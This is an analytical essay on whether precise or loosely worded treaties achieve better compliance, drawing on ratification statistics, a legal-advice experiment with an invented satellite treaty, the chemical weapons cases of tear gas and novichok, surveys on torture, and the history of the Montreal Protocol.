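The discharge limit and the equipment rule were both exact, so precision cannot explain the gap. Tanks were easier to check than discharges, and the equipment rule also moved the decision from the captain to the ship's owner. A captain could break the discharge limit on any voyage, but the owner had to make only one expensive choice about equipment, and port officials could check the tanks for years afterwards.

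Morrow found a similar pattern in war. Compliance varied by issue and was lower where individuals had more scope to commit violations on their own. A government may fully intend to keep a rule that thousands of soldiers can each break, and clearer wording will not do much to prevent those violations.

Precision still matters to checking, because an inspector needs to know what to look for. A rule requiring "adequate" tanks would have led to arguments in every port. So precise wording seems necessary to make a rule checkable, but not sufficient. This is a problem for the statistical studies. If precise rules also tend to be the ones that outsiders can verify, a study that scores only the wording will attribute the effect of inspections to the wording.

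### Does precision cost members?

A treaty that works well for its members may still do little if important states stay out. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) tested whether stricter treaties deter states from ratifying. They studied 220 environmental treaties and about 160 countries from 1950 to 2000. For each year, they recorded whether each country that had not yet ratified a treaty did so, which gave them 538,036 observations.

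They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Some of their examples show the limits of this definition.

| Treaty | Numerical targets | Monitoring or enforcement | Dispute settlement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | No | No | Yes | Soft |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard |
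| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard |
| Whaling convention | Yes | No | No | Soft |
| Desertification convention | Yes | No | Yes | Hard |

The whaling convention counts as soft even though it contains numbers, so the label reflects more than precision. But Spilker and Koubi reported the same result whether they required only one of the features or all three.

Hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification in a given year than soft ones. The difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point, because ratification is rare in any one year, but it adds up over time. If a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, the chance that it has joined after twenty years is 64 per cent. With yearly odds 24 per cent lower, that chance is about 54 per cent. For many countries, then, a hard treaty probably delays membership rather than preventing it.

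The delay may lead to further delay, because countries were more likely to ratify once others had, particularly others in their own region. Domestic politics can also add to it. The odds of ratifying were about a third lower for countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority in the legislature than for countries that need no legislative approval.

Treaties that offered technical or financial assistance to developing countries had odds of ratification about 73 per cent higher than treaties that offered none. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a hard treaty with such assistance would have odds about a third higher than a soft treaty without it. These figures are averages over all countries, including rich ones, and do not prove that the assistance caused the ratifications. But they suggest that negotiators can attract members by offering assistance instead of making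 duties less exact.

Spilker and Koubi's study is much better evidence than Kassab and Zaki's comparison of five treaties, in which the vaguer texts attracted fewer ratifications. It still does not isolate the effect of wording. Spilker and Koubi acknowledge that their measure of obligations is crude, because it records whether a treaty has numerical targets but not how demanding those targets are. Governments may have been avoiding the cost of the cuts, in which case a vaguer treaty would also have deterred them if they expected to have to make the same cuts.

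### States choose the wording

Simmons warns that almost all studies of how treaties influence states cannot easily separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of whatever made states want it, because states write treaties for a purpose and then decide whether to join. In particular, governments find it easier to write exact rules when they understand the problem and broadly agree on what to do about it, and almost any treaty would do well under those conditions.

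Comparing the success rates of precise and vague treaties can mislead, as an invented example shows. Of 100 treaties, 50 address easy problems and 50 address hard ones. Easy problems get solved 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, whatever the wording. But 40 of the treaties on easy problems are precise, against 10 of those on hard problems, so precise treaties succeed 68 per cent of the time and vague ones 32 per cent.

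| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 precise treaties | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 (68%) |
| 50 vague treaties | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 (32%) |

Precise treaties appear to be more than twice as successful, although rewriting every vague treaty would achieve nothing.

Real differences between problems can be larger than this. Breitmeier and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14 regimes, many of them also in the database. In that study, the probability of a major or significant improvement in behaviour was 95 per cent when a capable regime dealt with a well-understood problem and no severe conflict of interest. It was 11 per cent when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem with a severe conflict.

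The standard remedy is to compare treaties on similar problems. Breitmeier and colleagues controlled for how well experts understood the problem, how far states' interests conflicted, how the regime made decisions and whether the more ambitious states had more power. Detailed rules were still associated with better results, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the scores for these factors are rough, and they omit others, such as a government's private intention to act anyway.

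Comparing a regime with its own past also helps, since the basic problem stays much the same. Breitmeier and colleagues did this with a model that included how detailed the rules were, along with features of the problem and the regime. It correctly predicted 80 per cent of the cases in which compliance rose from one period to the next. But only 41 per cent of the rises it predicted happened, and it missed every decline. Rules may also become more detailed because members have begun to cooperate, so even this comparison does not show which came first.

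Koremenos and Hong report that, across four fields of treaty-making, imprecise agreements were more likely than precise ones to give an international body authority over disputes. Any difference in compliance between the two groups may therefore partly reflect the presence of such a body. If these bodies improve compliance, a simple comparison would make precision look less useful than it is.

### Breaches that nobody counts

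Vague rules also make breaches harder to prove, because a member that does too little may have a plausible excuse. The same conduct can break an exact rule but comply with a vague one, as in the example of the ten states cutting emissions. A vague treaty may therefore have a higher reported compliance rate even if its members behaved no better.

This bias works against precise treaties, so a compliance study that finds an advantage for them may understate it. The bias may also partly explain why Morrow found no benefit from clarity between states that had both ratified, though the published result doesn't show this. It affects measures of effectiveness less, and it hardly affects Köppel and Sprinz's water samples.

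Expert scoring probably has the opposite bias. The same specialists filled in a regime's whole questionnaire, which covered more than 200 variables, and someone who thinks of the ozone regime as a triumph may remember its rules as clear and comprehensive. The database's organisers tried to limit this bias by choosing recognised experts, discussing their decisions with them and having two people work independently on 80 of the 92 components.

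The two often disagreed. Böhmelt and Pilster calculated that experts gave the same score for the detail of a regime's rules only 54 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced 27 per cent. A common way to express this is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.54 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 0.37*

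Böhmelt and Pilster considered this level of agreement satisfactory, but it is not high for a variable so important to their analysis. Random disagreement between experts usually makes a real relationship look weaker. If both experts tended to see successful regimes as well drafted, however, the relationship would look stronger than it is, and an agreement score could not detect this because both would make the same mistake.

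The definitions also create a more basic circularity. Experts judged the detail of the rules against what the problem required, so a high score already implies that the regime was adequate in one respect. In their 2011 article, Böhmelt and Pilster used this score to measure a regime's *success*, reasoning that a regime cannot have much effect without demanding rules. That may be reasonable for studying how the number of countries involved affects cooperation, which was their question. But using the score to test whether precise treaties work better would mean comparing precision partly with itself.

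Finally, the sample sizes overstate the number of independent cases. The 92 components come from 23 regimes, and two halves of the whaling regime share most of their members, history and politics. Adding more treaties would help with this but would not remove the selection problem, because states would have chosen the wording of those treaties too. Experiments can avoid the selection problem by giving people the same rule in different words, but they study readers instead of governments.

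## How do lawyers and the public read precise and loose rules?

Governments rely on lawyers to tell them what a treaty allows, and democratic governments must also consider what voters will accept. Two experiments tested how these two groups respond to precise and loose rules. Both randomly assigned the rule each person saw, which avoids the selection problem in the statistical studies.

### An invented satellite treaty

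For *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) asked 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers to write advice on an imaginary treaty. Canfil recruited them through student and alumni societies at five American law schools. A third were not American, and all had completed at least a year of graduate legal training. They took part through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The instructions suggested thirty minutes for the task, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

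The scenario is set in 2039, when orbits are crowded and every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that limits each to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. "Permitted" satellites do not count towards the limit. One country has invented a satellite called XNS. If XNS is restricted, launching it would take the country over its limit and break the treaty. Participants had to decide which category XNS belonged to and defend their answer in writing.

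Canfil randomly varied three features of the scenario, which made eight versions in all:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Familiar: XNS differs from earlier satellites only in small ways | Novel: XNS follows a path that never exactly repeats, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon |
| Treaty text | Specific: for example, a satellite orbits a "planetary barycenter" | Looser: for example, a satellite orbits a "gravitational centerpoint" |
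| Client | A neutral registration office that wants an unbiased answer | The government that invented XNS and considers it a top national priority |

A barycentre is the centre of mass that objects orbit. A planetary barycentre is one kind of gravitational centrepoint, so the looser term covers it and other cases too.

Canfil expected the specific text to work well for the familiar satellite and badly for the novel one, and used Hart's park to illustrate why. In 1885, a ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would have been perfectly clear, but it would not have covered the first "horseless carriage", which appeared a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered it. The problem is worse in international law because the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 court decision, lets states do whatever no rule forbids. A treaty that defines more exactly what it prohibits therefore also defines more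 exactly what it allows.

### What the lawyers advised

Participants answered whether XNS was restricted, with "don't know" as an option, and then rated their confidence. Canfil multiplied the two answers to get a seven-point score. If "restricted" counts as +1, "don't know" as 0 and "permitted" as −1, and confidence is rated from 1 to 3, scores range from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted).

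Canfil then estimated how each feature changed the score:

*score = baseline + a × novel + b × specific + c × (novel × specific) + d × government client*

Each feature is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The *c* term allows the effect of specific wording to differ for novel technology. Read as coefficients in this equation, the main estimates are *b* = 1.659, *c* = −4.837 and *d* = −0.272.

For the familiar satellite, specific wording therefore raised the score by about 1.7 points compared with the looser text. For the novel satellite, it lowered the score by about 3.2 points (1.659 − 4.837 = −3.178) on a scale six points wide. Both *b* and *c* were statistically significant at the 0.001 level.

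| | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text | Restricted, with the most confidence | Mostly permitted |
| Looser text | Restricted, with less confidence | Restricted |

The top left result is what Abbott and colleagues would expect, and the top right is the exception. Both groups of lawyers considered the same novel satellite. Those who read the specific text typically argued that the treaty permitted the satellite and that only a formal amendment could restrict it. Those who read the looser text reasoned by analogy with earlier satellites and appealed to the drafters' aims.

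The client made surprisingly little difference. Working for the government that wanted to launch XNS lowered the score by only 0.272 points, which was not statistically significant. The client may still have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the wording.

The client did change the reasons that participants gave. Canfil compared the arguments for restricting XNS using software that finds recurring themes in text. Advisers to the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the treaty. Advisers to the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy, and warned that a launch could damage the country's reputation. They presented restraint as in the client's own interest.

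### How far the experiment goes

The specific text failed partly because Canfil designed the experiment with a term that did not fit the new orbit. A specific term that happened to cover XNS would have held up. The experiment shows what happens when an invention falls outside a precise rule, but not how often real inventions do so. Drafters can't know this in advance either, which is why Canfil favours general terms.

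The looser text made two of the four varied provisions more general and the other two vaguer, which is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about vague treaties. Canfil mixed the two kinds of change deliberately to make the test harder. Earlier research associated vagueness with evasion, so if lawyers still favoured restraint after reading the mixed text, the general provisions had presumably outweighed the vague ones.

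That is a reasonable inference about the mixture, but nobody in the experiment read a text that was only vague. Even the looser Orbital Convention had a category of restricted satellites and a limit of 1,000. A treaty that only required "appropriate measures" against crowding might have restrained nobody. Canfil's claim that vagueness leads lawyers to disagree rests on theory and earlier research, not on this experiment.

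Average scores can also hide disagreement. A group can average +1 because everyone in it leans slightly towards restriction, or because two-thirds are certain that the treaty restricts XNS and one-third are certain that it does not. Canfil calls the effect of general wording "convergence", but the main estimates show only that answers were restrictive on average and that the averages for the two clients' advisers were similar.

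Finally, the contestants' advice may not reflect how states behave. The contest rewarded clear, logical and persuasive writing, and a senior law professor was among the judges. Contestants had little to lose by disappointing an imaginary government, but real legal advisers may lose influence or their jobs if they disappoint theirs. Canfil acknowledges that some governments ask lawyers only to justify a policy already chosen, and that others don't consult lawyers at all. A government may also accept that a weapon is illegal and use it anyway.

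### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil added two histories of chemical weapons to show how legal readings affect real decisions. The first is about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". There is little evidence that the negotiators discussed tear gas, and members continued to use it in policing.

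In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used powerful new forms of tear gas in combat. The Johnson administration argued that these were more humane than ordinary weapons because they were not designed to kill. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects soon passed. In private, officials worried that the line between lethal and non-lethal chemicals was unclear, and one of the new agents was known to kill at least 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Critics pointed out that the protocol made no exception for non-lethal gases. Johnson then stopped the army from using the agents without his approval.

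The United States had helped to write the protocol but had never ratified it. The wording became a more serious obstacle in 1969, when the Nixon administration wanted to join to gain influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. An internal review concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" favoured the reading that covered tear gas. Only two American allies, Australia and Portugal, had agreed to openly support the reading that excluded it. Officials considered ratifying with a formal exception for tear gas, but thought this would amount to admitting that the protocol prohibited it.

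President Ford eventually issued an executive order renouncing the use of tear gas in war, with some exceptions for defensive uses, and the United States joined the treaty. The treaty's general wording had made the American position hard to defend, even though the United States was powerful and had not yet accepted the treaty. Canfil argues that a list of the gases known in 1925 would have put the country under much less pressure.

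The wording worked slowly, however, with about ten years between the first reports and Ford's order. American combat troops had left Vietnam by then, so giving up tear gas was a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1965. In return, the United States also wanted a stronger position in the coming talks. Without that incentive, the same wording might have had little effect.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments used an explicit rule, rather than analogy, to settle a question that the general wording had left open to argument for years. The text reproduced by the University of Oslo states that each member "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". It separately allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

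### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil presents the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as the opposite case, a long and detailed treaty that failed because it was too specific. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, originally omitted the novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a novichok in Salisbury, England. According to Canfil, other governments could not accuse Russia of breaking the convention until they had amended the lists to include the chemical.

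This misreads the convention. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. A toxic chemical is "any chemical" that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its effect on life processes. Under the same article, the schedules identify chemicals for "the application of verification measures" and are not a complete list of what the treaty bans.

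Experts call this definition by purpose the *general-purpose criterion*. For example, a factory may make a poisonous chemical for medicine, but nobody may use it to poison people. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), which Canfil cites, states that the convention already prohibited using novichoks as weapons before they were listed. Chemistry World makes the same point and compares the case with the use of chlorine in Syria, which was also a breach although chlorine is not listed.

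Governments accused Russia of a breach within days of the Salisbury nerve agent attack. On 14 March 2018, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW called the attack a violation of the "fundamental prohibition" in Article 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (Wilson, *Update on the Use of Nerve Agent in Salisbury, United Kingdom*, 2018). The next day, the leaders of France, Germany, the United States and Britain said in a joint statement that any such use of a nerve agent by a member state was "a clear violation" of the convention (UK government, *Salisbury attack*, 2018).

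The OPCW had a narrower role. It sent a team to collect samples, and its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The published summary did not name the chemical or identify who had used it. Wilson later acknowledged, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (2018), that neither the British analysis nor the OPCW report identified the country that had made the chemical. Britain based its case against Russia on intelligence, motive and past conduct.

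Canfil also writes that everyone agreed Russia was behind the attack, but Russia called the accusations "unsubstantiated" in a reply to the European Union (Russian Federation, 2018) and has consistently denied having developed novichoks. The public dispute was largely about what had happened rather than whether the convention allowed it.

Canfil also wrongly states that the Skripals and four other people died. Both Skripals survived, and Yulia left hospital on 9 April. The only person who died was Dawn Sturgess, of nearby Amesbury, who fell ill in June after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

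### What the missing list entry did change

The gap in the schedules still mattered because the schedules determine which chemicals members must routinely declare and inspectors must check. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the novichok programme by the 1990s but kept it out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon. Britain asked Russia about novichoks in 2000, and Russia replied that it had nothing it was required to declare. Wilson told the OPCW that the Soviet Union had probably developed novichoks partly to get around international controls.

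Updating the list took about twenty months. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of novichoks in October 2018. Russia made a rival proposal, which covered far fewer chemicals in those two families but added others, and then formally objected to the first proposal. After Russia dropped the most disputed part of its own proposal, the members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

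The new entries show the difference between general and specific wording. Two cover large families of related molecules. Canfil cites an estimate that the Western proposal included at least 300 billion possible structures, many with low toxicity. A third entry, from the Russian proposal, covers a single novichok of a different chemical type. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that listing one compound instead of its whole family left a loophole for closely related compounds.

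In August that year, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The agent appears to have been a novichok of the type that Costanzi and Koblentz had warned about, and the updated schedules still did not cover it, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A broad entry would have been harder to evade than the narrow one, which had failed within months, but it might have brought many harmless substances under strict controls.

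The convention is a mixed case. Its general prohibition applied to novichoks without an amendment, as Canfil's theory would predict, but its lists of specific chemicals became outdated. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, also stresses the limits of using lists to implement a general ban, and recommends that members reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion. But inspectors still need lists, because a factory can check whether it makes a listed chemical far more easily than an inspector can establish what somebody intends to do with an unlisted one.

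The case also shows that legal clarity can achieve little by itself. If Britain's account is right, Russia used a weapon that the convention plainly prohibited and denied it. The convention's general wording did not prevent the attack, though it supported the accusation. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

### Public opinion on torture

Lawyers may read a treaty closely, but most voters never see the text. Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) tested whether the public cares about the law and which of its features matter. The Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?* (2013) summarises the results.

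The first survey, in 2008, gave 2,737 American adults a scenario about a prisoner of war and asked whether they approved of torturing the prisoner for information. Of those told nothing about the law, 44 per cent approved, compared with 38 per cent of those told that international law prohibits torture. The effect was larger when the scenario described the prisoners as insurgents, or when the other side was abusing American prisoners, although people might be expected to care less about rules in these situations.

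The second survey, in 2010, had 6,101 respondents and tested separately the three properties that Abbott and colleagues had distinguished. Respondents read different descriptions of the law. For example, some read that its rules were precise, and others that they were imprecise.

| Property of the law | Change in approval of torture, high compared with low | Among conservatives | Among liberals |
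|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | No discernible effect | – | – |
| Precision | Down 8 points | Down 9 points | Down 4 points |
| Delegation | Down 5 points | Down 6 points | No significant effect |

Precision and delegation therefore mattered more than whether the law was binding. The evidence that precision mattered more than delegation is weaker. If half the respondents saw the high version of each property and half saw the low version, each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the three-point gap between precision and delegation could be due to chance.

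Political views also affected the results. In the first survey, a simple statement that torture was illegal lowered approval among liberals by 10 points and had no detectable effect on conservatives. In the second, conservatives responded more strongly than liberals to precision and delegation. Wallace concluded that only highly developed legal rules could change conservatives' views. If so, precise rules may add most to public support for complying with a treaty among the voters who are least impressed by international law in general.

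These respondents were reacting to a description of the law as precise, not comparing two texts. Someone who hears that a rule is "imprecise" may infer that the rule is weak or that experts disagree about it. The survey also can't show whether a change of a few points in public opinion would alter how a government treats its prisoners. Wallace cautioned that the findings needed testing in other settings.

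Wallace and Canfil both found that precise rules had advantages when people judged something familiar. Torture is an old practice, so a ban on it does not have to anticipate an invention. Canfil's example of a novel satellite shows that the advantage can disappear when technology changes, which makes the result relevant to fast-moving fields such as AI.

The statistical studies have a gap because the International Regimes Database has no separate score for how many cases a rule covers. A narrow rule with exact terms can get the best possible score for precision and still fail when an industry invents a substitute that it doesn't cover. Whether the rule works again depends on how easily the treaty's members can change it, which was an early test for the ozone treaties.

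## Did the ozone framework lead to stronger rules?

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a loose convention followed by strict rules. Governments agreed on a general duty in 1985 and a 50 per cent cut in CFCs in 1987, and by 1992 they had agreed on a complete phase-out. It is less clear whether the loose convention helped to produce the strict rules, because governments were negotiating limits on CFCs before they signed it.

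In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland identified the threat CFCs pose to ozone high in the atmosphere, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs last for decades and release chlorine when they break down at that height. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, an overview from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

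### The protocol that failed in 1985

In 1981 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a working group to draft a framework convention. By 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed adding controls on CFCs, and the group began drafting a protocol alongside the convention.

UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records why the protocol failed. Canada, the United States and four other countries wanted to let each state choose from four controls, which mostly targeted aerosol sprays. The European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a ceiling on production capacity. The American delegate objected that the ceiling was far above current production, so irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The EEC replied that the other plan was little more than a short-term ban on aerosols. UNEP's figures gave the EEC's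 argument some support, since aerosol use of the two main CFCs had halved since 1976 but other uses had grown by 56 per cent.

Each side was largely asking the other to adopt a rule that it already followed itself. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and the EEC already had a capacity ceiling. Both proposals were fairly precise, but neither would have required its sponsors to change much.

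The group sent both texts to the Vienna conference in March 1985, but the conference adopted neither. It instead adopted the convention, with its duty to take "appropriate measures", and a separate resolution on CFCs. In the resolution, printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), the conference asked UNEP to reconvene the negotiators, hold a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and call a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". These follow-up steps were much more precise than the convention.

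The drafters had always expected protocols to follow the convention, but many of them wanted the first one adopted with it and accepted the two-year wait as a fallback.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That January, UNEP's director had told negotiators that the historical data did not yet show a significant loss of ozone from human activity.

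Talks on the protocol resumed in December 1986. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), UNEP's deputy head mentioned the ozone hole in his opening speech, and Argentina expressed concern about ozone loss so close to South America. The negotiators had five new background documents, including scientific assessments and the results of the workshop, which had compared control strategies against agreed criteria.

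Positions had changed considerably. The United States now proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The EEC offered to limit production itself, perhaps at 1986 levels, and to review the science before going further. The production limit was stricter than its old cap on capacity, which would have let factories increase output.

The delegates still disagreed about what to count. Canada proposed national quotas for emissions, based 75 per cent on national income and 25 per cent on population. Others thought emissions were too hard to measure. Some developing countries feared that a freeze on production would leave them permanently dependent on the existing producers. The American draft used "adjusted production", which closely resembled the protocol's eventual formula for consumption.

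Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below it from mid-1998. It also froze consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years.

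### How a 50 per cent cut became a phase-out

The parties tightened these limits twice in five years, at London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much of the original five CFCs industrialised countries could consume under each version, as a share of their 1986 consumption.

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
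| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The imaginary country with a baseline of 1,400 weighted tonnes could have used 1,120 tonnes in 1997 under the original protocol. After London its limit for that year was 210 tonnes, and after Copenhagen it was zero, apart from agreed essential uses.

The parties made these changes by adjustment, but needed amendments to control additional chemicals. The London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment added the pesticide methyl bromide and HCFCs, which many companies were using to replace CFCs.

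| Step | Adopted | In force | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | March 1985 | September 1988 | 42 |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 16 |
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| London Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 |
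| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 27 |

The adjustments took effect in less than half the time the London Amendment needed. The table understates the difference, because the adjustments bound every party on the same day, while an amendment can take many more years to bind them all.

The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so their power to outvote a reluctant state has mattered less than it might seem. That power may still have helped them reach consensus, since a government that expects to lose a vote has more reason to compromise.

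With the Kigali Amendment, the parties extended the system beyond ozone-depleting substances to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace CFCs and HCFCs, and in 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Under the amendment, each country reduces its HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent from its baseline, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the legal justification for including HFCs came from the Vienna Convention's broad duties. The convention requires its members to prevent "adverse effects" from changes to the ozone layer, and its definition of that term includes changes in climate. A narrower text might have left HFCs outside the regime. Broad wording helped here much as it did in Canfil's satellite experiment.

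However, the wording only allowed the parties to act. They still had to negotiate for seven years and adopt an amendment, which 23 of the protocol's 198 parties had not ratified by October 2026. Early results are good. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and world HFC production and consumption fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023.

### Trade limits and money

A state that stays out of an environmental treaty can usually enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs. The Montreal Protocol made this less attractive by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the original controlled chemicals from these states, and from 1993 they could not export those chemicals to them. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing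 that it complied with the Protocol's limits.

The effect of these rules grew with membership. A non-member can trade with the rest of the world when few countries belong to such a treaty, but loses its main suppliers and customers once most large economies have joined. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the protocol. The number of states that joined because of the restrictions is difficult to measure, since nearly every country eventually joined and other incentives changed at the same time.

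The largest of those incentives was the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created at London. Through it, industrialised countries pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries face when they comply. If a factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that avoids CFCs costs $2.6 million, the extra cost is $600,000. Developing and industrialised countries have the same number of seats on the fund's executive committee.

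China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. The timing suggests that the fund mattered, and it fits Spilker and Koubi's finding that countries more readily ratify treaties that offer assistance. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029, which is $695 million, including $360 million in new money.

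### Expert panels and the procedure for breaches

The protocol requires its parties to review its limits at least every four years, using the latest evidence from three permanent panels. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third the technology and cost of alternatives. Engineers from industry serve on the third panel, so governments can learn from people who would have to use a substitute whether it works. The panels only advise, and the parties decide what to change.

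In 1990 the parties also adopted a procedure for handling breaches, which they made permanent in 1992. A country that is struggling to comply can raise its own case, as can another party or the secretariat. A committee of ten countries examines the case and recommends a response to a meeting of all the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the protocol. A suspended country could face the restrictions on trade with non-members.

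Both the managerial school and its critics can therefore cite this treaty as support. It helps countries that cannot comply, as Chayes and Chayes recommended, but Downs and colleagues could point to the trade restrictions that back up this help.

### Russia misses the deadline

Russia tested the procedure in 1995. Its economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories were still making CFCs. Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine together told the other parties that they could not meet the 1996 phase-out and asked for more time.

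The limit was too precise for anyone to present continued production as a reasonable reading of the text. The committee treated the request as an admission of a future breach, and the parties did not change the deadline. They supported international funding for Russia on the condition that it provide better data and make progress on a phase-out plan. They also allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals only to a small group of former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions.

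Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it did not count as a developing country. The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, helped instead, and donor governments paid through the World Bank to close the factories. Russian CFC production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

Russia broke the rules despite their precise wording, but that wording kept the argument focused on money and timing. Russia faced the funding and the export restrictions at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this case. The case suggests that a clear rule works better when there is some way to help a country that has broken it.

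### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The next major test involved hidden production of CFC-11, which had been widely used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported almost no production anywhere. Old foam and equipment would continue to leak, but the leaks should have slowly declined.

In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Changes in the weather could not explain the whole slowdown. Concentrations had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a northern source, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

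Two further investigations linked the emissions to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and found 18 companies that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind to work out where the air had come from each time CFC-11 levels rose. The team traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

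China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened its monitoring, although it disputed the scale of the problem. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. The parties never formally found China in breach.

The zero limit helped because any substantial new production had to be illegal. But the protocol's reporting system did not detect the illegal production, since illegal producers do not report to their governments. Independent atmospheric measurements revealed it about six years after it began, from stations that happened to be downwind of the source. Large parts of the world still have few stations. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

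The parties also discussed an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas. They encouraged members to share their measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The parties have phased out about 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer will take much longer to recover because CFCs already in the air last for decades. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

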